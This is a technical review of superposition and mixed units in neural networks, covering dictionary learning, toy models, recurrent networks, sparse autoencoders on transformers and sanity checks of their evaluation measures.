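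Arora and colleagues describe a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition", by which they mean a weighted sum. Their dictionary also has more atoms than the vectors have dimensions, so the atoms must overlap, as they do in the later use of "superposition". But here a word has several meanings, rather than a unit. The vector for "tie" contains all its senses at once, even in a sentence about a football match, because the table holds one vector per word regardless of context. For a network's running state, the question is which features are present at a particular point in a particular text.

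### Codes for faces and photographs

*Decoding The Thought Vector* (Goh, 2016) applied the same idea to deeper networks and cited Arora and colleagues as a precedent. A "thought vector" is the vector that an encoder network produces to summarise its input and passes to a decoder network. Other researchers had averaged the vectors of smiling faces to get a smile vector, and adding it to another face's vector made that face smile.

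In a section titled "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", Goh suggests that if some directions have meanings, the whole vector may be a sum of such directions. Goh argues that there can be many more of these directions than the vector has numbers if only a few are present at a time, and that a sparse recovery algorithm can still find them. Goh compares this to tagging each picture with a few labels from a very long list. This is essentially the later account of superposition, applied to trained neural networks with several layers.

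Goh ran k-SVD on vectors from two networks. The first was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, trained on photographs of faces. The atoms k-SVD found corresponded to properties such as the angle of the head, lighting, facial hair and expression. The second was NeuralTalk2, which uses a convolutional network to turn a photograph into a vector and a recurrent network to turn that vector into a caption. Goh decomposed the vectors from the convolutional network. Some atoms stood for objects, such as scissors, and others for phrases, such as "holding a cat" or "a group of".

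Goh judged the atoms by eye. Goh looked at pictures whose vectors contained a given atom, though selected examples like these may not be representative. Goh also passed atoms through the decoder, or added them to existing vectors, and inspected the output. Adding an atom to a face's vector changed the face, so the decoder responds to these directions. This is stronger evidence than the matching pictures, but Goh reported neither how many atoms had a clear effect nor a comparison with random directions.

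The decomposition also helped explain errors in the captions. The caption for one photograph of a keyboard and some Lego figures left out the figures. The image vector contained an atom for keyboards and another that Goh labelled "skateboarder", which seemed to respond to the figures. The recurrent network had therefore received some information about the figures but did not use it in the caption.

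Goh left open whether these networks store information as sparse sums. He asked whether the structure came from the data or from particular architectures, and whether sparse coding was the true model or "just an approximation to how the data is really represented".

### Sentence summaries from a recurrent encoder

Trifonov and colleagues followed Arora and Goh but used vectors from a recurrent network. They trained an autoencoder made of two GRUs, one to compress a sentence into a vector of 500 numbers and the other to reproduce the sentence from it. They then ran k-SVD on these vectors, with 2,000 atoms and a limit of 15, 20, 50 or 100 atoms per sentence. They did this for photo captions from the COCO dataset and for lines from films.

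Where Goh had relied on visual inspection, they used an automatic measure of interpretability. For each atom, they took the ten sentences that used it most and calculated how similar the sentences were to one another. One of their three similarity scores uses word meanings, so that "car" and "truck" count as close. It is always negative, and a score closer to zero means more similar sentences. To check whether an atom stayed consistent beyond its strongest examples, they also scored ten random sentences from all those that used it. They did the same for the 500 original units:

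| Dimensions scored | Captions, top ten | Captions, random ten | Film lines, top ten | Film lines, random ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| Atoms, *k* = 100 | −3.08 | −3.11 | −1.99 | −2.01 |
| Atoms, *k* = 50 | −3.03 | −3.10 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| Atoms, *k* = 20 | −2.88 | −3.08 | −1.91 | −2.01 |
| Atoms, *k* = 15 | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |

Pairs of random sentences scored −3.12 for captions and −2.06 for film lines. On captions, the atoms scored higher than the units when each sentence could use only 15 or 20 atoms. On film lines, the units had the higher top-ten score at every setting. Most of the similarity disappeared outside the top ten. Even with *k* at 15, random captions that shared an atom were only slightly more alike than captions chosen at random.

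The measure would make a dimension that tracked a grammatical property through very common words look meaningless, because Trifonov and colleagues removed such words before comparing sentences. One dimension, from a different model in the same paper, consistently picked out captions beginning with "there is a" but scored −3.47, worse than random pairs.

The sparse codes also lost information. The researchers trained classifiers on the codes for film lines and tested them on eleven standard language tasks. The k-SVD codes did worse than the original vectors on all eleven, at every value of *k*. With *k* at 15, accuracy at identifying question types fell from 77.6 to 70.2 per cent, and the correlation with human ratings of how related two sentences are fell from 0.61 to 0.33. If the atoms had been the features the network used, replacing each vector with its largest atoms should have lowered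 the scores less.

Trifonov and colleagues got better results by building sparsity into the network. Following a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, they kept only the *k* largest numbers in the sentence vector during training and set the rest to zero. With *k* at 15, this model's top-ten score on film lines was −1.76, better than −1.85 for the ordinary network's units. But this method changes the network instead of explaining an existing one, so we learn little from it about how an ordinary LSTM or GRU stores features.

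None of these dictionaries described an LSTM's cell state as it changes from word to word. Arora and colleagues used one vector for each word in the vocabulary, Goh used one for each picture, and Trifonov and colleagues used one for each sentence. A feature such as "inside a quotation" can switch on and off within a sentence, so finding it would require recording the cell state after every character and decomposing those vectors. The size of the problem was not an obvious obstacle, since Trifonov and colleagues had already fitted dictionaries to hundreds of thousands of vectors of 500 numbers each, about as many numbers as in the cell state of Karpathy and colleagues' largest single-layer LSTM.

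## Why a unit comes to carry several meanings

Goh and Trifonov et al. fitted dictionaries to trained networks without knowing which features those networks represented, so they could not check the atoms they found against known features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage et al. avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. They trained very small networks on artificial inputs and examined which features each network kept and which directions it used to represent them.

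### A network with known features

Each input `x` is a list of *n* feature values. A value is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector `h` of *m* numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)
```

Column *i* of `W` is the direction of feature *i*. The transposed matrix `W^T` reads along the same directions, `b` adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero. Training minimises a squared error in which each feature has an importance `I_i`:

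```
L = Σ I_i (x_i − x'_i)²      (summed over inputs and features)
```

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always represented the five most important features at right angles and did not represent the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became active less often, the network represented more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. The first overlaps were antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions.

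Representing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature but causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up part of every feature that overlaps with it. In a linear network, this interference always adds more error than representing the extra feature removes. The ReLU makes the extra feature worthwhile by removing some of the interference. If only one feature is active, any feature that points away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, the correct value. A slightly negative `b` also removes small positive interference. Most of the remaining errors come from inputs with several active features, and as features become rarer, these inputs become rare even faster.

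### Two features on one unit

The smallest example is the case mentioned earlier of two opposite features on one unit, which stores `h = f1 − f2`. The network reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). Suppose each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, and take 0.9 and 0.3 as example values:

| Active features | Share of inputs | h | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
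|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only, at 0.9 | 4.75% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Feature 2 only, at 0.3 | 4.75% | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are active, which happens on 0.25 per cent of all inputs, or 5 per cent of the inputs on which feature 1 is active. In those cases, the smaller value disappears and the larger one shrinks by the amount of the smaller.

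If both features have an importance of 1 and each is active with probability *p*, the average loss from sharing is *p*²/3, or about 0.0008 when *p* is 0.05. Storing only feature 1 and always guessing the average for feature 2 gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, or about 0.016, which is 19 times as large. When *p* is 0.9, sharing is worse, with a loss of 0.27 compared with about 0.10 for a dedicated unit. The two losses are equal when *p* is 4/7. If the features differ in importance, sharing is still better when *p* is 0.05 unless one feature is less than about a 37th as important as the other.

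Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, sharing the unit and dedicating it to one feature, much as this kind of calculation predicts. They call the switch a phase change.

An LSTM cell could store two features this way because its value can be positive or negative. The gates that take the cell's output as input at the next step use a sigmoid, which maps strongly negative inputs to nearly zero, so they could serve in place of the ReLU. Someone who looked only at the cell's high values, as one does with LSTMVis, would see what appears to be a detector for feature 1 alone.

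### Which features share a unit

The basic toy network has no privileged basis, so it can show which features overlap but not which units carry several features, except when there is only one unit. To study individual units, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five units. When features were active often, units tended to carry one feature each. As features became rarer, more units carried several, and some networks had units of both kinds.

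For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 of these networks and showed the one with the lowest loss, although they say typical solutions often looked similar. A bigger weakness is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task, and training tends to produce networks that bypass it. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require the hidden ReLU, and found that networks could compute this in superposition.

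How often features occur together affects which ones share a unit. When two features often occur together, the toy network gives them orthogonal directions if it has room. With less room, it places them close together, so that each strengthens the other's reading. With even less room, it merges them into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, because they never interfere with each other. Prieto and colleagues stress that interference between correlated features can be constructive, whereas most work on superposition has assumed uncorrelated features.

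Dalvi and colleagues found an LSTM neuron that is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, which fits the pattern of opposite directions. A verb is not in both tenses at once, so the two properties can share a neuron without interfering with each other. But it would be just as reasonable to call tense a single feature with two values, in which case the neuron isn't mixed.

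Which features share a unit depends partly on which ones occur together in the data, so separately trained networks may mix the same features. Dalvi, Bau and their colleagues ranked units using correlations between models. In these rankings, a unit that reappears in every model is probably not an accident of one training run, but it could still carry several meanings.

The choice of loss can also affect how many features each neuron handles. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Language models train on neither loss, and Elhage and colleagues say "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

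### Networks that hold several words at once

The psychologists Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*. They trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once on the same units. The network developed units that responded to a single letter or word, and developed more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

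They explain this by the *superposition catastrophe*, a term from earlier work on the brain. Suppose four words have these patterns over four units:

```
A = (1, 1, 0, 0)      B = (0, 0, 1, 1)
C = (1, 0, 1, 0)      D = (0, 1, 0, 1)
```

Each pattern alone identifies its word. But A and B add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do C and D, so the sum does not show which pair the network is holding. If each word had its own unit, every pair would produce a different sum. "Superposition" here means adding the patterns of several items, not storing more features than dimensions.

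A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, tested when selective units appear. The researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat either single words or lists of up to nine words in order. Each word combined one of ten first letters, one of ten vowels and one of ten final letters, giving 1,000 possible words, and the training vocabulary contained 30 or 300 of them. They scored a unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activation on any word with that letter minus its highest activation on any word without it, with a perfect detector scoring 1.

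| Training | Vocabulary | Units with a selectivity beyond ±0.1 | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 0 | 81% |
| Single words | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists | 30 | 0 | Very poor |
| Lists | 300 | 33 | Excellent |

Selective units appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary, and five repetitions gave the same pattern. Even then, only 33 of the 200 units passed the test for at least one letter, and only 14 reached a score of 0.5.

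Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one at a time. The network still handled words without the unit's letter correctly almost every time, but it failed on words with the letter in about a quarter of cases, with large differences between units. Removing the best detector of "i", which scored 0.99, had no effect. Removing a second "i" unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an "i". The second unit may have compensated for the loss of the first, but redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, since the network also still worked without its only detector of "x".

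### Whether the two results conflict

The toy model predicts that features will share dimensions if they are rarely active together and have dedicated ones if they often are. Longer lists make features active together more often, which should favour dedicated dimensions. A given letter occurs in about 10 per cent of single words but in about 61 per cent of nine-word lists. Two letters from different positions, such as a first letter and a vowel, occur together in 1 per cent of single words and in about 38 per cent of nine-word lists. The squashing function on the hidden units also gives them a privileged basis, which favours single units over other orthogonal directions.

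So the results do not contradict each other. But this account doesn't explain why lists from the 30-word vocabulary produced no selective units, since letters occur together at least as often in those lists. Bowers and colleagues suggest that with so few words the network could resolve an ambiguous sum by defaulting to a familiar combination, which would also explain why it did so badly on new words. If they are right, co-activation favours selective units only when the network can't use familiar combinations to resolve the ambiguity.

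The network that developed selective units also trained for longer. It received 15 million training trials, compared with 3 million for lists from the small vocabulary and 1 million for single words, which may explain some of the difference in selectivity.

Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, tested the hypothesis again on recurrent models of short-term memory, including LSTMs. Increasing the potential for the superposition catastrophe did not lead to more highly selective units, but Martin found more selectivity when similar inputs had similar outputs. The evidence that co-activation produces selective units in recurrent networks is therefore mixed, although the toy model gives good reason to expect the effect.

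### Storing a feature with its age

The word-list task required outputs in the right order, which the toy model of 2022 did not. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) extended that model to recurrent networks. Its task requires the network to output each input exactly *k* steps after receiving it. With a delay of three, the network must hold the current input and the previous three, and keep track of their order.

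If the recurrence is linear, the state is a sum in which each input has a direction that depends on its age:

```
h_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_(t-1) + w_2 x_(t-2) + ...
w_(s+1) = W_h w_s
```

The recurrent matrix `W_h` moves every stored value to its next direction at each step, so a single input feature needs *k* + 1 directions for a delay of *k* steps. With only two units, a delay of two requires three directions, which must overlap. Sharma and colleagues call this *temporal superposition*.

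A ReLU on the output again makes some overlap harmless. Values stored in directions that point away from the output direction give a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network can keep them there until they are due. For a delay of three and inputs that are zero 99 per cent of the time, the best network with a linear recurrence effectively turned the stored value by 90° and shrank it to 43 per cent at each step. A new value starts at right angles to the output direction. After one step it points the opposite way, after two it is at right angles again, and after three it lines up and the network outputs it. It lines up again four steps later, but by then it has only about 3 per cent of the strength it had when it was output.

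The arrangement fails when inputs are too close together. If one value is due while another is one step old, the younger one points the opposite way and, for inputs of equal size, is about five times as large. The sum is negative, so the network outputs zero. With frequent inputs, the best networks used a different solution, in which the directions they used covered about 90° instead of 270° and old values faded smoothly. The trade-off is the same as in the two-feature example, except that the interference is now between two occurrences of the same feature.

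Sharma and colleagues then gave a two-unit network with a nonlinear recurrence five features of slightly decreasing importance. It kept a feature for the entire delay or not at all, since a value that fades before it is due is useless:

| Delay | Features kept | Directions in use | Directions needed for all five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
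| 5 | 1 | 6 | 30 |

The two units never held more than six directions, so a longer memory left room for fewer features. The table shows the best of 100 trained networks at each delay, which are not typical of what training produces. To see how common such solutions were, the researchers trained 1,000 single-feature networks for each combination of architecture, delay and sparsity, and counted those that met rough criteria for the expected geometry. The share ranged from 8.2 to 53.5 per cent, and among fully nonlinear networks it never exceeded 31.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the low shares partly to the difficulty of training networks with only two units.

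Larger networks gave some support. A network with ten units kept ten features through a delay of two with almost no interference, which takes 30 directions. In all 1,000 networks with 100 units and 75 features, the values still waiting were on average on the harmless side of the output directions, although some networks failed to recall values when they were due.

None of these networks had gates, and text rarely calls for a fixed delay. A quotation can end after ten characters or 200, and the network doesn't need to track how long it has been open. An LSTM cell with its forget gate at 1 keeps the same direction for a value as it ages, so it can record that a quotation is open without recording for how long. Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell has to track age, but it does so through the size of one number. In results they call preliminary, Sharma and colleagues saw something similar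 when they varied the delay at random between 0 and 10. Many networks placed a feature's directions along a single line, with the age partly encoded in the distance from zero.

Temporal superposition seems more likely in an LSTM when exact position matters, as in "two words after the subject". A cell involved in it might respond to one word immediately and to another two steps later, so it would look mixed to anyone who compared its activity only with the current word.

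### Other causes of mixed units

A unit can also be mixed for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. One is the rotation described earlier, which mixes features across units even though their directions are orthogonal. A research note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, adds nonlinear representations and compositional codes. In a compositional code such as a binary code for letters, five units can give each of 26 letters its own pattern, but each unit responds to about half the alphabet, and no unit or direction stands for a single letter.

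Training can also mix features by accident. Weights start at random values, so one unit may happen to respond to two features, and training may strengthen both responses even if other units are free. Such coincidences need not be rare. If 100 features each settled on one of 512 units at random, about ten pairs would share a unit, while more than 400 units would remain unused. Shi and colleagues note that mixed units arise in models with spare capacity. They also report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

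If one LSTM cell responds to both quotations and plural subjects, the first thing to check is whether the network's predictions get worse when both are present. If the cause is rotation, the network can still read each feature exactly from the whole memory, so a plural subject should not make it worse at predicting the closing quotation mark. If the features' directions overlap, because of superposition or by accident, predictions should get worse when both are active, unless the network has another copy of the information.

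Comparing networks of different sizes can help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Superposition should become less common as the number of cells approaches the number of useful features, and there should be little reason for it beyond that point. Accidental sharing should decline only gradually, roughly in proportion to one over the number of cells, and should continue even when cells outnumber useful features. Rotation need not decline as networks grow. The single-layer LSTMs that Karpathy and colleagues trained in four sizes would suit this test, but none of the cells they published come from that series.

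Retraining the network from different random starts gives further evidence. If superposition is the cause, features that share a cell should tend to be ones that rarely occur together, and similar pairs should share a cell again after retraining. If the sharing is accidental, the pairs should change from run to run and show no relation to co-occurrence.

A stronger test would change the training text. If a cell represents both quotations and web addresses, researchers could put many more web addresses inside quotations and retrain the network from several random starts. If superposition is the cause, the two features should now usually get separate cells, or at least directions that no longer cancel. Neither rotation nor accident gives a reason to expect this change.

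## Sparse autoencoders tested on transformers and recurrent networks

Retraining a network on altered text can help show whether two features share a cell because of superposition, but only if someone has already named the features. In 2023, two groups used sparse autoencoders to look for unnamed features in transformers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from another network's activation vectors, without labels.

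### From activation vector to sparse code and back

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this design:

```
f  = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)      (encoder)
x' = W_d f + b_d                    (decoder)
L  = ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ f_i            (loss)
```

Here `x` is one activation vector, and each column of `W_d` is an atom. The encoder subtracts an offset, calculates one number per atom and sets the negative numbers to zero. The result, `f`, is the sparse code, which usually has many more entries than `x` but few above zero. The decoder multiplies each atom by its entry in `f`, sums the results and adds the offset back.

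The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries in the code, multiplied by a constant λ, and it discourages the autoencoder from using many atoms at once. The loss uses this sum instead of a direct count of active atoms because the count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. The sum also makes active entries too small. If a vector consists of one atom at strength 1, an entry of *c* gives a loss of (1 − *c*)² + λ*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the code would contain 0.9 instead of 1.

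k-SVD, which earlier researchers ran on word, image and sentence vectors, searches separately for the best few coefficients of each vector and never uses more than *k* atoms. A sparse autoencoder calculates the whole code in one pass through fixed weights, and the number of active atoms can vary.

The single pass is fast but less accurate. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three directions from the earlier two-unit example, spaced 120° apart, as their weights, with no offsets. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the memory is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder's readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives both active features half their true strength. A search restricted to positive coefficients would pick one of the two atoms, add the other to fit the remainder, and refit both coefficients to the correct value of 1.

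Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the autoencoder. They chose it partly because it could scale to the 8 billion activation vectors they wanted to use. They also worried that an iterative search might be too powerful and recover features that the transformer itself cannot access. Much like the encoder, the transformer's layers can extract features only with matrices and simple nonlinear functions.

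In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it. That assumption is less safe for recurrent networks. In the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the direction in which the network stored a word's effect could differ from the direction that determined how much of that effect it kept.

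### The 2023 comparisons with neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. Its MLP, the part that processes each position in the text separately, had 512 neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron, so the neurons form a privileged basis and are a stronger baseline than coordinates of the residual stream would be. The main dictionary had 4,096 atoms, but the researchers set aside 460 that were rarely or never active.

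One member of the team scored how interpretable atoms and neurons were, without knowing which was which. To avoid judging only the strongest examples, he saw text from 11 ranges of activation between zero and the maximum, and scored each range separately. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for the atoms' ranges and 0 for the neurons'.

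In a second test, Anthropic's language model Claude described each atom or neuron from examples, then used the description to judge which words that atom or neuron would make more likely. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for atoms and 58 per cent for neurons, so the atoms' margin over guessing was three times as large. This test is especially useful because the autoencoder learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output.

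One atom responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the text on which the atom was active, and 98 per cent where it was strongly active. The atom gave substantial weight to at least 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained an atom whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the feature in both networks.

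Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia transformers, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored atoms with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 describes an atom from five passages that activate it strongly. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the atom's activation on every word of ten other passages, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

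In the early layers of the smaller model, the atoms scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions, principal components and the directions from independent component analysis, a method for finding directions whose values are statistically independent. By layer 4, the directions from independent component analysis scored about as high as the atoms, and in the final layer the atoms were hardly better than the alternatives. Single coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected in a residual stream.

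Even in layer 1, where the atoms scored best, the descriptions were often poor. The first five atoms in that layer's dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The dictionaries also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 25 means that predicting the next word is roughly as uncertain as choosing among 25 equally likely words.) In the one-layer transformer, the reconstruction kept 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions.

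### Random transformers and nearly random dictionaries

If a dictionary reveals what a network has learned, a dictionary trained on a network that has learned nothing should be different. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary on the result. Many of the new atoms responded to a single word, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

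In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the check to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights matched in mean and variance. A language model described 100 atoms from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words activated the atom. The scores for trained and random transformers were often similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits the result from the one-layer transformer.

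Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred. This suggests that random transformers score well because they still turn the same word into similar vectors, so a dictionary finds atoms for individual words, which are easy to describe. Atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones, and the automated scores did not reflect this difference.

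Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary random instead of the transformer. They worked mainly with the transformer Gemma-2-2B and used dictionaries with 32 times as many atoms as dimensions. In one version, training could move each atom only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. These restricted dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

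| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Atoms kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one atom | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The restriction still leaves atoms considerable room to move. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one. Each atom could raise its cosine with a real feature from about 0 to about 0.6, although it would stay closer to its random start. These results therefore do not show that purely random atoms are as good as learned ones.

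When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the atoms completely, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the fact-editing score to around 0.6. But the fixed atoms could still match an ordinary dictionary at detecting a named concept, with an accuracy of 0.70. In a dictionary of more than 70,000 atoms, some will track almost any given concept by luck. They present the results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

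They also built synthetic vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps only the *k* largest entries of its code, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the other types recovered three of the 3,200. The data contained enough information to recover the directions, but a decent reconstruction did not indicate whether an autoencoder had recovered them.

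In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports an even larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on sums of 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no autoencoder recovered the full set, and on average at most 3.6 per cent of the directions had a close match. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, with about 75 to 123 atoms active at a time. Because this exceeds the number of dimensions, almost any dictionary could reconstruct the data. The result applies mainly to autoencoders whose sparsity penalty is too weak to keep the code sparse, but it gives good reason to report the number of active atoms alongside the reconstruction error.

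### Circuits made of neurons

The comparison with neurons has also changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the Arora of the word-sense study) measured how many neurons the transformer Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". Lakretz and colleagues had found two decisive LSTM units for the same task.

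They looked for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons that can produce the behaviour while all other neurons are held at their average activations. They scored each circuit on how much of the model's preference for "have" over "has" remained in that test, and on how much disappeared when they instead fixed the circuit's neurons and left the others alone. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each word position, scored almost perfectly on both measures, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder atoms were no smaller.

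Earlier comparisons had favoured atoms partly because they used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline. That output comes after a matrix has mixed the neurons together, so its coordinates have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method for ranking neurons closed the remaining gap with atoms. It estimates each neuron's effect on the output using a simplified copy of the model that treats the nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers.

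They then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Weakening or strengthening a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples.

Neurons in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning. The 200 neurons are enough for one kind of sentence, but each may do something unrelated in other text. The result is therefore compatible with the low scores neurons received in 2023, when the test was whether a neuron makes sense across all text. But it weakens the argument that researchers need a dictionary to find small circuits. LSTMs also apply elementwise functions to their cells, so any dictionary for an LSTM should have to outperform the cells themselves.

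### Order stored as magnitude

Sparse autoencoders assume that a network stores features as directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found small recurrent networks that appear to store some information in another way. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, chosen at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, each symbol the network produced became its next input.

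The researchers first tested whether the network stored the symbol at each position in its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for that position. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied a position's dimensions from the state for one sequence into the state for another, and checked whether the network produced the intended mixture of the two sequences. In a variant of the test, they looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring symbols.

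The third test was for a code based on magnitude. Suppose symbols A and B have directions *a* and *b*, and each new symbol enters the memory at a tenth of the strength of the one before. The sequence B, A, B then becomes *b* + 0.1*a* + 0.01*b*. The strongest component is *b*, so the network outputs B. When B is fed back as input, the network subtracts *b* at full strength, which leaves 0.1*a* + 0.01*b*, and the strongest component is now *a*. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network must peel off one layer to reach the next. To test for it, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then replaced one symbol with another by adding the scaled difference between their vectors.

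This is how often each intervention worked:

| Units in the GRU | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The gates' behavior is consistent with the intervention results. In a network with 64 units, the gates that admit new input closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered more weakly than the last. In the network with 1,024 units, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each group of units held one symbol. Elementwise gates make this form of storage the easiest because they act on each unit separately.

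A separate direction for each of the 30 symbols at each of nine positions would require 270 directions, but a 64-unit network has room for only 64 at right angles. The network could fit more through superposition, which lets directions overlap. The networks with temporal superposition used overlapping directions for a similar purpose. The failure of the subspace tests doesn't rule out superposition in the small GRUs, because a method that assigns each dimension to one position cannot represent overlapping directions. The scaling test isn't decisive either, because it let each unit decay at its own rate, and unequal rates change a symbol's direction as well as its size.

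Probes provide better evidence for the magnitude code. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could decode the whole sequence from the state in one step. Probes succeeded only if they removed one symbol at a time, as the network does. When the researchers trained networks of the same size without feeding their outputs back, the order of the symbols was much easier to decode, so the magnitude code seems to depend on the feedback.

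A sparse autoencoder would probably find an atom for each symbol in such a network but lose most of the order. Later symbols add so little to the memory that the sparsity penalty would remove them, and a symbol that occurs twice would appear as one atom at slightly greater strength. The task suits this code unusually well because the network needs the symbols only in their original order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs could learn the same solution but did not test this.

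### A game-playing LSTM read channel by channel

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a convolutional LSTM trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. A convolutional LSTM replaces each hidden unit with a *channel*, a grid with one value for every square of the board, and applies the same weights at every square. The network has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move.

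The researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would leave each square. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Each probe combined 192 numbers per square, 64 from each layer, so it described a direction in activation space and did not show whether individual channels carried the plan.

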